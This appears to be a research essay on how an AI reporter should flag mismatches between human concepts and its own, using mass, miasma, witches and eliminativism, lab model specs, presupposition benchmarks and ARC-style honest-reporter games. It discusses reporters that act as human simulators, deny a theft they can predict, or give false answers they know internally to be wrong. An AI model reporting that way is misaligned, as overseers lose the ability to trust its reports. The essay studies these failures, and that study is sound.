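A reporter that flags selectively needs a rule for when to flag, and we can derive a fairly good one from Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Field's example is Newton's word "mass", which has two possible successors, rest mass, m, and relativistic mass, γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, and that a body's mass does not depend on how it is moving. Relativistic mass makes the claim about momentum true and the claim about motion false, and rest mass does the reverse. Field concluded that nothing in Newton's usage picked out one of them, so "mass" *partially denoted* both and fully denoted neither.

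Newton had no reason to notice the difference between relativistic mass and rest mass. Physicists recover classical mechanics from relativistic mechanics by letting the speed of light go to infinity in the formulas (Rivadulla, 2004), and in that limit γ is 1 and the two masses are equal.

Many sentences containing such a word are still true or false. Let D be the set of things that a term partially denotes, and write φ(d) for a sentence φ with the term taken to mean d. Then

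φ is true if φ(d) holds for every d in D, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither.

This suggests that an AI should assert φ in the first case, deny it in the second, and say which d makes it true in the remaining case.

Suppose two particles with rest masses of 4 and 8 units travel side by side at 0.6 times the speed of light. At that speed the Lorentz factor γ is 1.25, so their relativistic masses are 5 and 10 units.

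| Sentence | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heavier particle has twice the mass of the lighter one | True (8 and 4) | True (10 and 5) | Yes |
| The lighter particle's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False (4 × 0.6c = 2.4c) | True (5 × 0.6c = 3c) | Yes, if you mean relativistic mass |
| The lighter particle has the same mass as when it was at rest | True (4 and 4) | False (5 and 4) | Yes, if you mean rest mass |
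| The force needed to speed up the lighter particle is its mass times its acceleration | False | False | No |

Along the direction of motion, the force is γ³m times the acceleration, which here is about 7.8 times, not 4 or 5. This explains the last row, which may look surprising because "force equals mass times acceleration" is the most famous thing Newton said about mass. The physicist Strassler warns that relativistic mass seems at first to preserve Newton's equations for both force and momentum, but does not preserve both.

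The AI still doesn't need to mention the mismatch to the engineer asking about a lorry, because the two masses of a 40-tonne lorry at 30 metres per second differ by about 0.2 millionths of a gram.

Not everyone would accept the two middle columns. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, Thomas Kuhn held that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass are different concepts with different referents, even at low speeds where measurement can't separate them. On that view D is empty and even the claim about the lorry needs a comment, which seems too strict to be useful. A physicist who thinks Newton was talking about rest mass would keep only one column and have nothing to flag. Papineau argues that imprecise definitions seldom make it indeterminate what theoretical terms refer to. If he is right, the columns will usually agree and the AI will seldom need to add a comment.

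The miasma case shows that the rule needs an addition. Lewis would look for the one thing that best fits the officer's word, while on Field's approach both the stench and the contamination can stay in D. "There is miasma in this house" is then true of both in the original house, so the rule recommends a plain "yes", and the officer opens the windows. The officer has inferred, without asking, that "Opening the windows will get rid of the miasma", which is true of the stench but false of the contamination.

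So the AI should apply the test both to the sentence in the question and to the conclusions that the person is likely to draw and act on. It can answer plainly if every candidate gives the same answer and supports those conclusions. If not, it should say which candidate it means. The officer's platitudes about miasma are a short list of conclusions to check. The AI must check them against its own model, because in the officer's model "miasma is present" always implies that fresh air will help.

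The same test works for Alice. "Not sick" is enough for a friend who wants to know whether Alice can come to dinner, but hospital staff deciding whether she may visit patients with weak immune systems should hear about the bacteria.

The rule doesn't specify which candidates belong in D. Physicists can list both candidates for "mass", but a large network might have dozens of internal variables that each fit a human word slightly differently. If the AI counts them all, it will flag nearly everything. If it drops the poorer fits, it needs a standard for how close a fit must be to count. Lewis had no sharp standard for this, and Field's account doesn't provide one.

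### New words and taught concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need many new words to talk with AI systems. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and expect even concepts the two seem to share to differ on close inspection. Familiar labels make this easy to forget. OpenAI researchers, for example, found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and people came to call it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the network's version probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

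One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can always stand in for a new term. This is partly true, but it would be like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Words also combine more easily than long descriptions do, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary, represented by a list of numbers that the network receives whenever the word appears. The researchers put the word into prompts, pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one, and adjust only those numbers until the word makes the preferred responses more likely. In one test, a Gemma model had to find a secret number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20 per cent even after 100 guesses, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. When the prompt included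 a new word for variety, Gemma's guesses varied much more and it was much more likely to find the number.

That experiment taught a human concept to a machine, whereas a flag has to convey a machine's concept to a human. The researchers tried this too, with a word for what Gemma rates as a good response. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each instruction, then trained the word on the highest and lowest scorers. Gemma scored responses to requests for something "extremely" good in this sense 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The gap is small, but when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. That fits its earlier scoring, in which refusals often came lowest, so a person could learn something about the model from the refusal.

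Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small Gemma model seven new words and then asked it what they meant. The words stood for such things as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and each had 2,100 training examples. On 100 new questions, the words closed on average 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the examples. The researchers then asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and used the summary in place of the word. The summaries closed 83 per cent of the gap, although nobody had trained Gemma on a description of any of the words. Single synonyms did much worse, and the first one that Gemma offered closed 25 per cent on average.

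Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its single-sentence word, which was odd. When the researchers requested "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and those of a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 to 4. Both models apparently take "lack" to mean something like "brief", though no English speaker does. A flag could fail in the same way if it used familiar words but meant something different from what the reader supposes. Substituting a description for the word wouldn't expose this, because that test measures the description's effect on a model, not what a person understands by it.

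Chess players have learned machine concepts without any words at all. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it considered worse, and looked for a direction in its internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. In symbols, they wanted a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

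v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the preferred line and the worse one. They then discarded most of what they found. A test of whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A comparison with human games, meant to remove concepts that people already had, took out 27.1 per cent of the rest.

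Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 after. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

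Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves, and the experiment had no comparison group to rule this out. The concepts had also already passed a test of teachability, and the players were among the best in the world. So some machine concepts can be taught to some people, but a health officer given a randomly chosen concept would probably do much worse.

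The researchers deliberately avoided verbal explanations because any description in ordinary language ends up resembling concepts people already have. Their closest description of one concept was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which they consider an oversimplification. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also reports that after the lesson players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps out of habit. Similarly, the officer might understand germs and still open the windows.

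### The laboratories' published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should answer questions. They wrote the rules for ordinary conversation, but some also apply to questions about miasma.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows its AI, Claude, to answer within a framework without endorsing it, as long as the context makes the presumption clear. Claude can therefore answer "miasma" without a caveat when a historian asks what a Victorian doctor would have found in the house. This doesn't cover the officer, who believes in miasma, because nothing in the conversation indicates that "yes" holds only within a theory the AI rejects. Anthropic's honesty rules also allow statements that nobody would take as sincere claims, such as those made while playing devil's advocate or another character (Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*), but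 the officer would take "yes" as sincere.

Anthropic also wants Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and not to create false impressions with technically true statements. Lewis defends the plain answer, but an AI that says "yes" while expecting the officer to think of bad air comes close to violating the second requirement, even if Lewis is right about what the word means.

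OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which contains its rules for models, around five values in October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Earlier versions were more detailed. Under the early 2025 guidelines that Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should state their assumptions, ask clarifying questions when appropriate and express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a rule of thumb that a model should mention its uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. That is very close to flagging a mismatch only where it changes a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so this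 is probably still roughly what OpenAI intends.

In the officer's case, the AI may be sure of everything that is going on in the house and unsure only of how to apply the word "miasma". If it treated this as ordinary uncertainty, it might say "there is probably miasma", which would be worse than either "yes" or "no". Rules about mistaken assumptions fit better. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Such guidance suits a question about phlogiston well, but it is less suited to one about "mass", whose premise is very nearly true. Neither company seems to have a rule for choosing between two counterparts, or for how large a mismatch must be before a model mentions it.

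### What "you" means to a chatbot

AI systems already face this problem when people ask about the systems themselves. "You" normally refers to one person with one body and one memory. When someone says it to a chatbot, it might refer to the trained network, the present conversation, or the whole service, including any notes it has saved about the user.

Field's rule sorts the questions fairly well. The answer to "Are you human?" is "no" on every reading, so the chatbot can say no. "Are you talking to anyone else right now?" needs a flag, because a popular network handles many conversations at once but this conversation has only one user. "Do you remember what I told you yesterday?" needs one too. Yesterday's chat normally leaves the network unchanged, and a new conversation starts without it, but the service may have stored a note and added it to today's prompt. A good reply might be, "I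 have a saved note that you are moving house, but I can't see the rest of that conversation." This uses only familiar words, and the user can tell what to repeat.

This case is easier than miasma in one respect, because developers know how the network, the transcripts and the notes work and can check whether a flag about memory is correct. It is also stranger, because training an AI to talk like a single continuous person may change how the AI behaves, whereas calling bacteria "miasma" has no effect on the bacteria. *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that AI systems don't need a human sense of self, separate from others and persisting over time, but may well acquire one because people shape them in their own image. In its constitution, Anthropic encourages Claude to work out what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, rather than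 assume that the human pattern applies.

The rule helps much less with a question such as "Do you mind being switched off?" People can list what "you" might refer to, but they have no agreed list of what "mind" might refer to in a neural network.

### Flags in words that people understand

A flag has to use words that its reader already knows or can learn. "It's in the water and has no smell" works because the officer's model includes water and smells. But if two of the AI's histories differ only in ways that the officer's model can't represent, the officer doesn't yet have words for the difference. As the AI's concepts get further from ours, flags become more important and harder to write. They may be clearest for miasma and mass, which people already understand, and useless for the messy internal categories that worry Christiano and colleagues most.

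The AI can often work around a mismatch by describing effects instead of causes. "Boil the water and the children will probably recover" is helpful to an officer who has never heard of bacteria. This works whenever the unfamiliar cause affects something that people can already name and care about. It doesn't help if the mismatch concerns the thing they care about, for example, if the AI's model has no good counterpart for "recover".

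Teaching is slower but can go further. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of things that learners can do with help but not yet alone, and they expect new words to work for concepts inside it. A concept far outside that zone might require a series of intermediate concepts, which an officer with two sick children upstairs doesn't have time to learn.

As a last resort, the AI can admit that the word fits badly in this case and that it can't explain how. That gives the officer a reason to wait or to call someone else. The admission is useful only if it is fairly rare, because an AI that added it to every answer would in effect be giving a standing notice.

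A harder problem is that developers can only reward good flags if they can recognise them. They can do this for miasma, but when no person understands the mismatch, they can't distinguish a correct flag from a plausible one. Training may then produce a reporter that flags only where people expect a mismatch, which would make it a human simulator for flags. The chess study suggests a partial remedy, which is to judge an explanation by what people can do after hearing it. Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in positions they had not seen before, and could do so without having to say what the concept was. Developers could test a flag by asking whether people who have read it make better predictions about new houses. But the chess answers could be scored because everyone could see which move AlphaZero preferred. Developers who are unsure whether a reporter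 is honest would need correct answers that don't come from the reporter, and they don't have these for cases that people can't check themselves.

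## Saying that the concept refers to nothing

Every flag described so far leaves the officer's word in use. "Yes, but it's in the well water" still implies that miasma exists and is acting in the house. Anyone who thinks the concept is fundamentally wrong will want the AI to say so.

The case for saying that a concept refers to nothing is easiest to see with a worse concept. Suppose a magistrate in the 1640s asks an AI which of three women is the witch. If the AI names one, she hangs. If it says only that none of them is a witch, all three go home, but the magistrate moves on to the next village, still sure that witches exist. It would also be appalling for the AI to pick the nearest counterpart, perhaps a woman whose neighbours blame her for their bad luck, and say that she is a witch "in that sense", even if it flagged where she differs from the magistrate's idea of a witch. He wants to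 know who harms people by magic, and without that part of the concept there is no reason to hold a trial.

The general argument is that people use concepts to draw conclusions. If the central conclusions are false, an AI that answers "yes" or "no" in the concept's terms does not correct them, so it should reject the concept before it says anything else.

### Churchland on beliefs and desires

Philosophers know this kind of argument best from eliminative materialism, the view that everyday talk about the mind belongs to a false theory. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, applied it to beliefs and desires. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set the argument out in steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

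1. Beliefs and desires are things that a theory, folk psychology, uses to explain what people do.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. The central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
4. So there are no beliefs or desires.

To support the first premise, Churchland points out that people explain each other's behaviour with rough laws. For example, someone who fears that it will rain wants it not to rain, and someone who hopes for good news and gets it is pleased. "Believes that *p*" works in these laws much as "has a mass of *n*" works in physics, except that *p* stands for a sentence and *n* for a number. He holds that such laws give words like "believes" and "fears" their meaning.

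For the second, Churchland lists things that folk psychology hardly explains, including sleep, memory, mental illness and how people catch a ball while running. He says that we use it to explain behaviour barely better than Sophocles did. People once explained the wind and the sea by their anger too, so the theory is now applied to fewer things. It also has no visible connection to neuroscience. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

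Even that may be too strong for beliefs. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich notes that several thriving branches of psychology, such as research on reasoning errors and on autism, seem to use beliefs and desires all the time. Miasma is a much better example of a concept that refers to nothing. In the London cholera outbreak of 1854, workers at a brewery near the Broad Street pump escaped the disease, while neighbours who breathed the same air and drank from the pump died. Germ theory explains this difference much better than a theory of bad air.

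Churchland also attacks the main way of rescuing a failed concept, which is to define it by a role that something fills. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. An alchemist could have answered the new chemistry by saying that "ensouled by mercury" only ever meant being disposed to shine, melt and so on. Alchemy would then be basically correct, and alchemists would have known how to make "gold", in a weak sense of the word. Churchland thinks that the same trick would save phlogiston, the four humours and any other theory, however wild.

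This objection isn't quite fair to Lewis, who required a near fit to satisfy most of what people believe about the thing. But it is a good objection to an AI that is allowed to drop parts of a concept's role until something fits the rest. Such an AI could find a counterpart for every concept, even "witch", so finding one would not be informative by itself.

### Why a bare "no" sounds like an all-clear

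If the AI accepts an argument like Churchland's about miasma, its shortest answer to "Is there miasma in this house?" is "no". That answer is true, but the children could still die if the person asking takes it to mean that the house is safe.

Bertrand Russell explained the difficulty in *On Denoting* (1905) with the sentence "The present King of France is bald". France has no king. On Russell's analysis the sentence claims that somebody is King of France, that nobody else is, and that he is bald. With K for being King of France and B for being bald, it becomes

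∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx).

"The King of France is not bald" is therefore ambiguous. The "not" can apply to the whole formula, which makes the sentence true, or to Bx alone, which implies that France has a king who is not bald. A listener who thinks that France has a king will understand it the second way.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). In his view, someone who calls the King of France wise takes for granted, or *presupposes*, that there is a king, rather than claiming it. When the presupposition is false, the statement is neither true nor false. If the speaker asked whether you agreed, you would say that the question didn't arise, because France has no king.

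Some of the officer's questions work this way. "Has the miasma left the bedroom yet?" presupposes that there was miasma in the bedroom. "Yes" sounds like permission to put the children back to bed, and "no" sounds like a reason to keep the windows open, but neither answer leads anyone to check the well.

"Is there miasma in this house?" is different, because it asks whether something exists instead of presupposing it. Write M for being miasma and H for being in this house. The two denials are

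"No, there is no miasma here": ¬∃x (Mx ∧ Hx)

"There is no such thing as miasma": ¬∃x Mx.

The second implies the first, but not vice versa. The officer already believes that some houses have miasma and others don't, and so would take a bare "no" to mean that this house is one of the healthy ones.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the officer thinks the house is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that 90 per cent of dangerous houses have miasma but only 10 per cent of safe ones do. On hearing "no", the officer would reasonably lower the chance of danger from 50 per cent to 10. Yet the AI would have said "no" about every house in the town, so its reply gave no information about this one.

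| Reply | What the officer is likely to do next |
|---|---|
| "No." | Leave the children where they are and inspect the house next door |
| "There is no such thing as miasma." | Ask what is making the children ill, or stop trusting the AI |
| "There is no such thing as miasma. Sewage has got into the well, and the water is making them ill." | Close the well |

The last reply is the best of them and is very close to a flag. Philosophers had the same difficulty when they first discussed eliminative materialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Cornman took Richard Rorty to be saying that talk about sensations denotes brain states, much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts supposedly denotes electrical discharges. That made it hard to say how eliminating sensations differed from reducing them to something else.

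The two replies still differ in practice for the officer. An officer who hears "yes, but it's in the water" may write "miasma present" in the ledger, but one who hears "there is no such thing" can't write that without ignoring the reply.

### Priestley's air

A single judgment about whether a word refers to anything may be too coarse. In the 1770s the chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas, which we now call oxygen, in which candles burned brightly and mice lived unusually long. He believed that burning materials release phlogiston into the air until the air can hold no more, so he took the gas to be air without any phlogiston and named it "dephlogisticated air".

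Lewis found the reference of "dephlogisticated air" indeterminate, but Philip Kitcher had argued in 1978 that it depends on the occasion. Bishop and Stich describe the version he published in 1993, in which speakers can fix what a word refers to in several ways. One way is to intend to use the word as others do, and so inherit its reference from earlier users. Sometimes Priestley meant whatever is left when one removes from air the substance that burning gives off. Burning gives off no such substance, so the term then referred to nothing. At other times he meant the gas that he and the mice were breathing, which was oxygen. So when he said that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air, he could have been stating an important new truth.

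What the officer means by "miasma" also varies. "Does miasma rise from the marsh at night?" is about the vapour in the theory, so the AI should say there is no such thing. But an officer who points at the sick children and says "I want this miasma out of the house" may mean whatever is making them ill. Replying that miasma doesn't exist would then miss the point, and a good doctor would respond to the request instead.

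An eliminativist can reply that speakers rarely have a single clear intention. Priestley presumably meant the gas in his apparatus and also took it to be air without phlogiston. The officer probably has a similar mix of intentions, and an AI that had to decide which one was dominant would often be guessing.

Bishop and Stich object to a different step. Even if a use of "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen in Kitcher's sense, that doesn't show that Priestley spoke truly unless that sense of "refers" is the one that determines truth. Other theories of reference give other results for the same remark, and Kitcher hasn't shown that his is the right one.

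Kitcher's remark that these writings contain "true doctrines trying to escape from flawed language" may help the eliminativist. If so, the AI could state those doctrines without mentioning phlogiston, for example by saying that the gas feeds a flame. In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, Ladyman (2011) takes a middle position, arguing that phlogiston theory got part of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms can count as referring, but that reference is not the key issue in deciding what successful old theories show about the world.

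### The premise about reference

The third premise of the eliminativist argument is that the central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing. This is a claim about language, and many philosophers reject it. William Lycan accepts that folk psychology is a theory and that it may be badly wrong, but he still expects beliefs to exist because he leans towards a causal-historical theory of reference. On such a theory, people introduce a word for something they have come across and pass the word on, and it keeps referring to that thing even if everything they say about it is false. On a description theory like Lewis's, a word refers to whatever fits, or nearly fits, what people say about it.

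In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stephen Stich argued that this dispute undermines the whole argument. Philosophers usually test theories of reference against their intuitions about imaginary cases. In Saul Kripke's most famous case, a man called Schmidt proves a great theorem and Kurt Gödel steals the credit. Most analytic philosophers say that someone whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem does not refer to Schmidt when using the name "Gödel", which favours the causal theory. But when Stich and three colleagues put similar stories to students in the United States and Hong Kong in 2004, most of the Hong Kong students gave answers that fit the description theory. Which group is right seems irrelevant to whether miasma exists.

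Stich once concluded that if no theory of reference is correct, there is no correct answer about whether beliefs exist. He now thinks that questions about what exists don't depend on a theory of reference in any interesting way. Inferring "there are no beliefs" from "the word 'belief' refers to nothing" requires the principle that something is a belief exactly when the word "belief" refers to it. Although this principle looks trivial, showing that it holds for the particular relation a theory calls reference is not, and Bishop and Stich know of nobody who has tried.

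Even on the causal theory, "miasma" may not refer to anything. According to Mallon (2006), in *‘Race’*, such theories usually include the condition that a word doesn't refer if people did not pick out a single kind of thing when they introduced it. The illnesses that people blamed on miasma have several causes, and the parasites that cause marsh fevers have little in common with the bacteria that cause cholera. But "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and nobody concluded that there is no jade.

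Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, offers the eliminativist a way to avoid the dispute. Scientists sometimes replace a loose everyday concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that required a planet to have cleared its orbit of debris, which excluded Pluto. It didn't have to find out what "planet" had meant before. Pinder suggests reading Churchland as doing the same for "belief", by stipulating that the word refers to whatever comes close enough to fitting the laws of folk psychology.

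An AI could do this explicitly: "If you mean a vapour from rotting matter that makes people ill when they breathe it, there is none here or anywhere else." That reply is honest whichever theory of reference is correct. But the method gives no reason to prefer elimination, because "contamination from filth" is also fairly exact, useful and close to what people meant, and on that definition the answer is "yes". It is probably safest to say as little as possible about the word. "No vapour is making these children ill" conveys most of what an eliminativist wants to say without any claim about what "miasma" refers to.

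### Keeping a word that refers to nothing

Mallon thinks arguments about reference have harmed the discussion of race, his own subject. Some philosophers say that races don't exist, others that they are social constructions, and others that they are, or once were, partly separate breeding populations. According to Mallon, the three groups agree on nearly all the facts. They agree that races have no biological essences that explain behaviour or character, that treating people as members of races has had large and often terrible effects, and that human populations were once more isolated than they are now. But each group uses the word "race" to refer to something different, either part of what they all accept or the essences that none of them believe in.

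Sceptics about race and people who think race is a social construction can make many of the same claims in different words. A sceptic can say that the United States owes redress to people whom others classified as black, while someone who thinks race is a social construction can say that it owes redress to black people. Mallon concludes that whether to keep using racial terms is a practical question that depends on things such as the harm they do, the communities they support and their use in righting past wrongs. Someone could consistently hold that the terms refer to nothing but people should keep using them, or that they do refer to something but people should stop.

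This is a strong objection to the view that "miasma refers to nothing" settles what the AI should say. But Mallon's philosophers can translate for each other because they already know the same facts. The officer doesn't know about the bacteria, and a word that is harmless between two epidemiologists may mislead someone who takes it literally. So an eliminativist can agree that the choice is practical and still argue that, for this listener, it is better to drop the word.

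Moral philosophers have examined in more detail what to do after concluding that a concept refers to nothing. In 1977 J. L. Mackie defended an *error theory* of morality, which holds that moral judgements are false because they claim that the world contains objective requirements, and there are none. People who accept this theory have disagreed ever since about how they should use moral language. The table sets out four of their proposals, with a rough equivalent for the officer.

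| Proposal | In ethics | In the officer's house |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the talk | Stop calling actions right or wrong | "There is no such thing as miasma. The well is contaminated." |
| Keep it | Go on making and believing moral judgements in daily life | "Yes, there is miasma." |
| Treat it as a fiction | Talk as if some actions were wrong, without believing it | "According to the miasma theory, yes." |
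| Substitute something else | Replace moral claims with similar ones that can be true | "Yes, if we use 'miasma' to mean contamination from filth." |

Richard Garner, an abolitionist, thinks that moral talk makes conflicts worse because it leads each side to believe it is objectively right. Jonas Olson would keep ordinary moral belief, partly because it helps people cooperate and resist temptation, and would reserve the error theory for philosophical discussion. Richard Joyce hopes that a moral fiction could give people some of the same self-control without the false beliefs. Matt Lutz prefers substitution, though all four can accept the same claim about what exists.

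Honesty rules out some of these choices for an AI. Olson proposes that people hold the moral belief in daily life. An AI that predicts illness from bacteria doesn't hold the corresponding belief about miasma, so a bare "yes" would be insincere unless Lewis is right about what the word means. A fiction is honest only if the listener knows it is a fiction, and the officer doesn't. Substitution is fine if the AI announces it. An AI that is certain there is no miasma could still answer honestly in at least three ways.

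Churchland recognized this too, imagining a future in which neuroscience has completely replaced folk psychology but most people still talk about beliefs, because "old ways die hard". Similarly, astronomers still say that the sun rises.

### How well language models correct false presuppositions

An AI that rejects a concept has to volunteer the correction, because the officer won't ask for it. Early language models were poor at volunteering corrections, even of ordinary factual mistakes.

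In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three specialist doctors review models' answers to questions from real cancer patients. The answers were mostly accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, but the models often missed false assumptions in the questions. A patient might, for instance, ask how to choose a hospice after wrongly assuming that no treatment is left. The researchers therefore wrote 585 questions with false presuppositions, which experts checked, and chose them to be difficult for models. None of the leading models they tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected more than 30 per cent of the false presuppositions.

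*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no good direct answer because of a false premise, missing information or a fact that nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them abstain 24 per cent less often on average. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

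*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, found that the models registered internally that a problem had no solution but answered it anyway, so a lack of knowledge was apparently not the main problem.

Newer work shows that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and worded each falsehood in five ways, for a total of 125 prompts. Minerva answered 29 of them wrongly, including 18 of the 25 that presupposed the falsehood but only 3 of the 25 that put it forward as a premise. The facts were the same, so the wording must have made the difference. In 25 of the 29 errors, the researchers could find the true answer in the model's internal activity while it was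 giving the false one. A reporter is supposed to prevent this failure, though the strongest current models are far larger than Minerva and may do much better.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models are less likely to make corrections they are capable of making when they get a routine request for help. Its benchmark has 300 false premises, including one in a request to summarise the educational philosophy of Stanford's president, Elon Musk. Sixty-two involve a false claim about what caused something, as the officer's mistake does. An officer who asks the AI to draft a notice about airing bedrooms may therefore be less likely to hear about the well than one who asks whether bad air causes disease.

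One could train models to check every presupposition, but if they check poorly, their answers to normal questions get worse, as *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found. The paper also points out that most questions people ask have true presuppositions, while many tests contain far more false ones than ordinary use does.

For example, suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of false presuppositions and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of true ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, half of them with false presuppositions, it makes 400 good corrections and 25 bad ones, which looks excellent. But if only 30 of the 1,000 questions have false presuppositions, it makes 24 good corrections and about 49 bad ones. People would soon learn to ignore its objections, including a correct one about the well.

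These tests also concern mistakes that people can state and look up, such as the claim that Musk is the president of Stanford. But a bad concept can mislead someone whose question contains no false statement. *XYBench* (2026) tests a related problem, in which people have the wrong idea about how to reach their goal but say nothing false. Someone who believes in miasma might ask, "How far should I open the bedroom windows at night?" The question doesn't mention miasma, and an AI could answer it correctly without addressing the belief.

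## Asking only questions that keep a clear answer

The officer who asks how far to open the bedroom windows wants the children to get better, a goal anyone can understand without a theory of disease. Suppose the AI proposes three plans: air the bedrooms, burn herbs in the yard, or close the well. The officer asks of each one, "Will the children be alive and well in a month?" The AI says "probably not" to the first two and "probably" to the third. The officer closes the well without either of them discussing whether miasma exists.

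Christiano and colleagues call this approach *narrow elicitation*. Developers seek honest answers only to questions that people already understand, and only where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone a new concept or decide how an old one applies to a strange case. Important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

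They would start with plain questions even if harder ones turned out to matter. That seems right, because a reporter that lies about whether the diamond is in the vault is no use for subtler questions. They also think honest answers to plain questions have a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but that claim is much more open to dispute.

### What counts as a failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies the problem as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker* looks for a situation where that training would produce a dishonest one. The breaker's example has to pass three tests.

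The AI must understand the question, which it does if it could predict how people would answer almost any follow-up question about what the words mean. Its answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually requires a question about something concrete and a central rather than borderline example. And the AI must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

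If a thief takes the diamond, leaves a fake, and the AI says the diamond is still there, the breaker wins. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, neither "it's still there" nor "it's gone" is clearly wrong, so the breaker can't win with that example.

Questions about miasma fail the same test, because the officer's idea of it is too vague to make any answer definitely wrong. "Yes", "yes, but it's in the water" and "there is no such thing" would all be acceptable. Narrow elicitation implies that an AI could safely give any of them, as long as it is honest about the children.

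### Asking why something looks normal

People can't avoid every borderline case. When one comes up, ARC would fall back on the history test and ask why a thing appears as it does, instead of whether it is what it appears to be.

Suppose a camera shows people going about their lives. Normally it does so because the people are there and nothing has happened to them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, actors, or machines built to look like people, or tiny computers might be controlling the people's neurons. Any of these arrangements could have produced almost any footage, and in these cases the footage looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the normal history from the others, but when the history isn't normal, it doesn't have to explain what happened.

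In the earlier examples of the chair, the strawberry and Bob, the test replaces an unclear question with a clear one.

| Case | Unclear question | Question that stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rebuilds a chair piece by piece in a minute, matching every part | Is it the same chair? | Does it look the same because nothing has happened to it? (No) |
| An AI assembles a strawberry from atoms | Is it a strawberry? | Did it grow on a plant? (No) |
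| A machine in Bob's brain makes him say "Paris" | Was the answer really Bob's? | Did he say it because he learned it at school? (No) |

The chair is a fast version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced over the years. People may never agree on whether it is the same ship, but they can agree that it looks the same because the shipwrights chose similar planks.

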